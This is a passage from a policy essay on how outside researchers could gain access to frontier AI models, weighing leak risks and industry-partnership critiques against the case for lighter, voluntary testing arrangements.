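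Compulsory access also creates a risk of leaks. Each additional person with access to a model's parameters is someone a spy could bribe or hack, and a thief who copied a powerful model could remove its safeguards. The Tony Blair Institute added that if Britain demanded too much access, other countries might demand the same and handle it less securely. These are strong reasons to give researchers only what each study needs. A team studying users may need only anonymised conversations, and one studying how a model changed in training could work on the developer's premises without taking anything away. Secure computing can reduce the risk further but not eliminate it, so a few studies may not be worth doing.

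Critics of industry partnerships worry that a developer could join one to improve its reputation, letting researchers study minor problems while telling the public that independent scientists were checking its work. Benesch and colleagues criticised the US government for relying on industry-dominated groups such as the Partnership on AI. They cited complaints from civil society organisations that the group had done little to change its member companies' attitudes. They attributed such failures to an imbalance of power between members that is "rarely solved by governance protocols".

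That is a serious objection to everything proposed here, because rules will achieve little if the developers can leave and the researchers have nowhere else to go. Public money, legal powers and a fixed notice period would reduce the imbalance, but probably not remove it. To limit what a company could gain by joining mainly for publicity, the consortium could at least forbid members from using its name in advertising and publish a yearly list of the access each developer had promised, given and refused.

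### The case for lighter rules

Some people who care about safety would reject most of these rules as too slow. In their view, the main aim is to find and fix faults, and only the developers' engineers can fix them. Engineers will speak more freely to outsiders they trust than to people who may publish what they hear. An informal group could start next month with five developers, while governments might take three years to set up a strict consortium that only one developer joined, and the models that had caused concern would be long out of date by then.

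The British and American institutes have already tested models before release under voluntary agreements, so voluntary testing can work. The Tony Blair Institute feared that turning the British institute into a regulator would damage its trusted position and its productive relationship with industry. Detailed rules written now could also lock in the wrong tests, since researchers still disagree about how to measure the risks.

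This argument is convincing for urgent faults, where a panel, an arbiter and a 21-day review would only get in the way. It is weaker when a developer wants to persuade the public that a model is safe, because people would have to trust a group that the developer could leave at any time.

Governments could allow both informal and stricter arrangements. Developers and outside experts could tell each other about urgent flaws under a short, informal agreement, as long as no company presented this as independent approval. A developer that wanted to tell regulators or customers that outsiders had confirmed its model's safety would have to accept the stricter rules.
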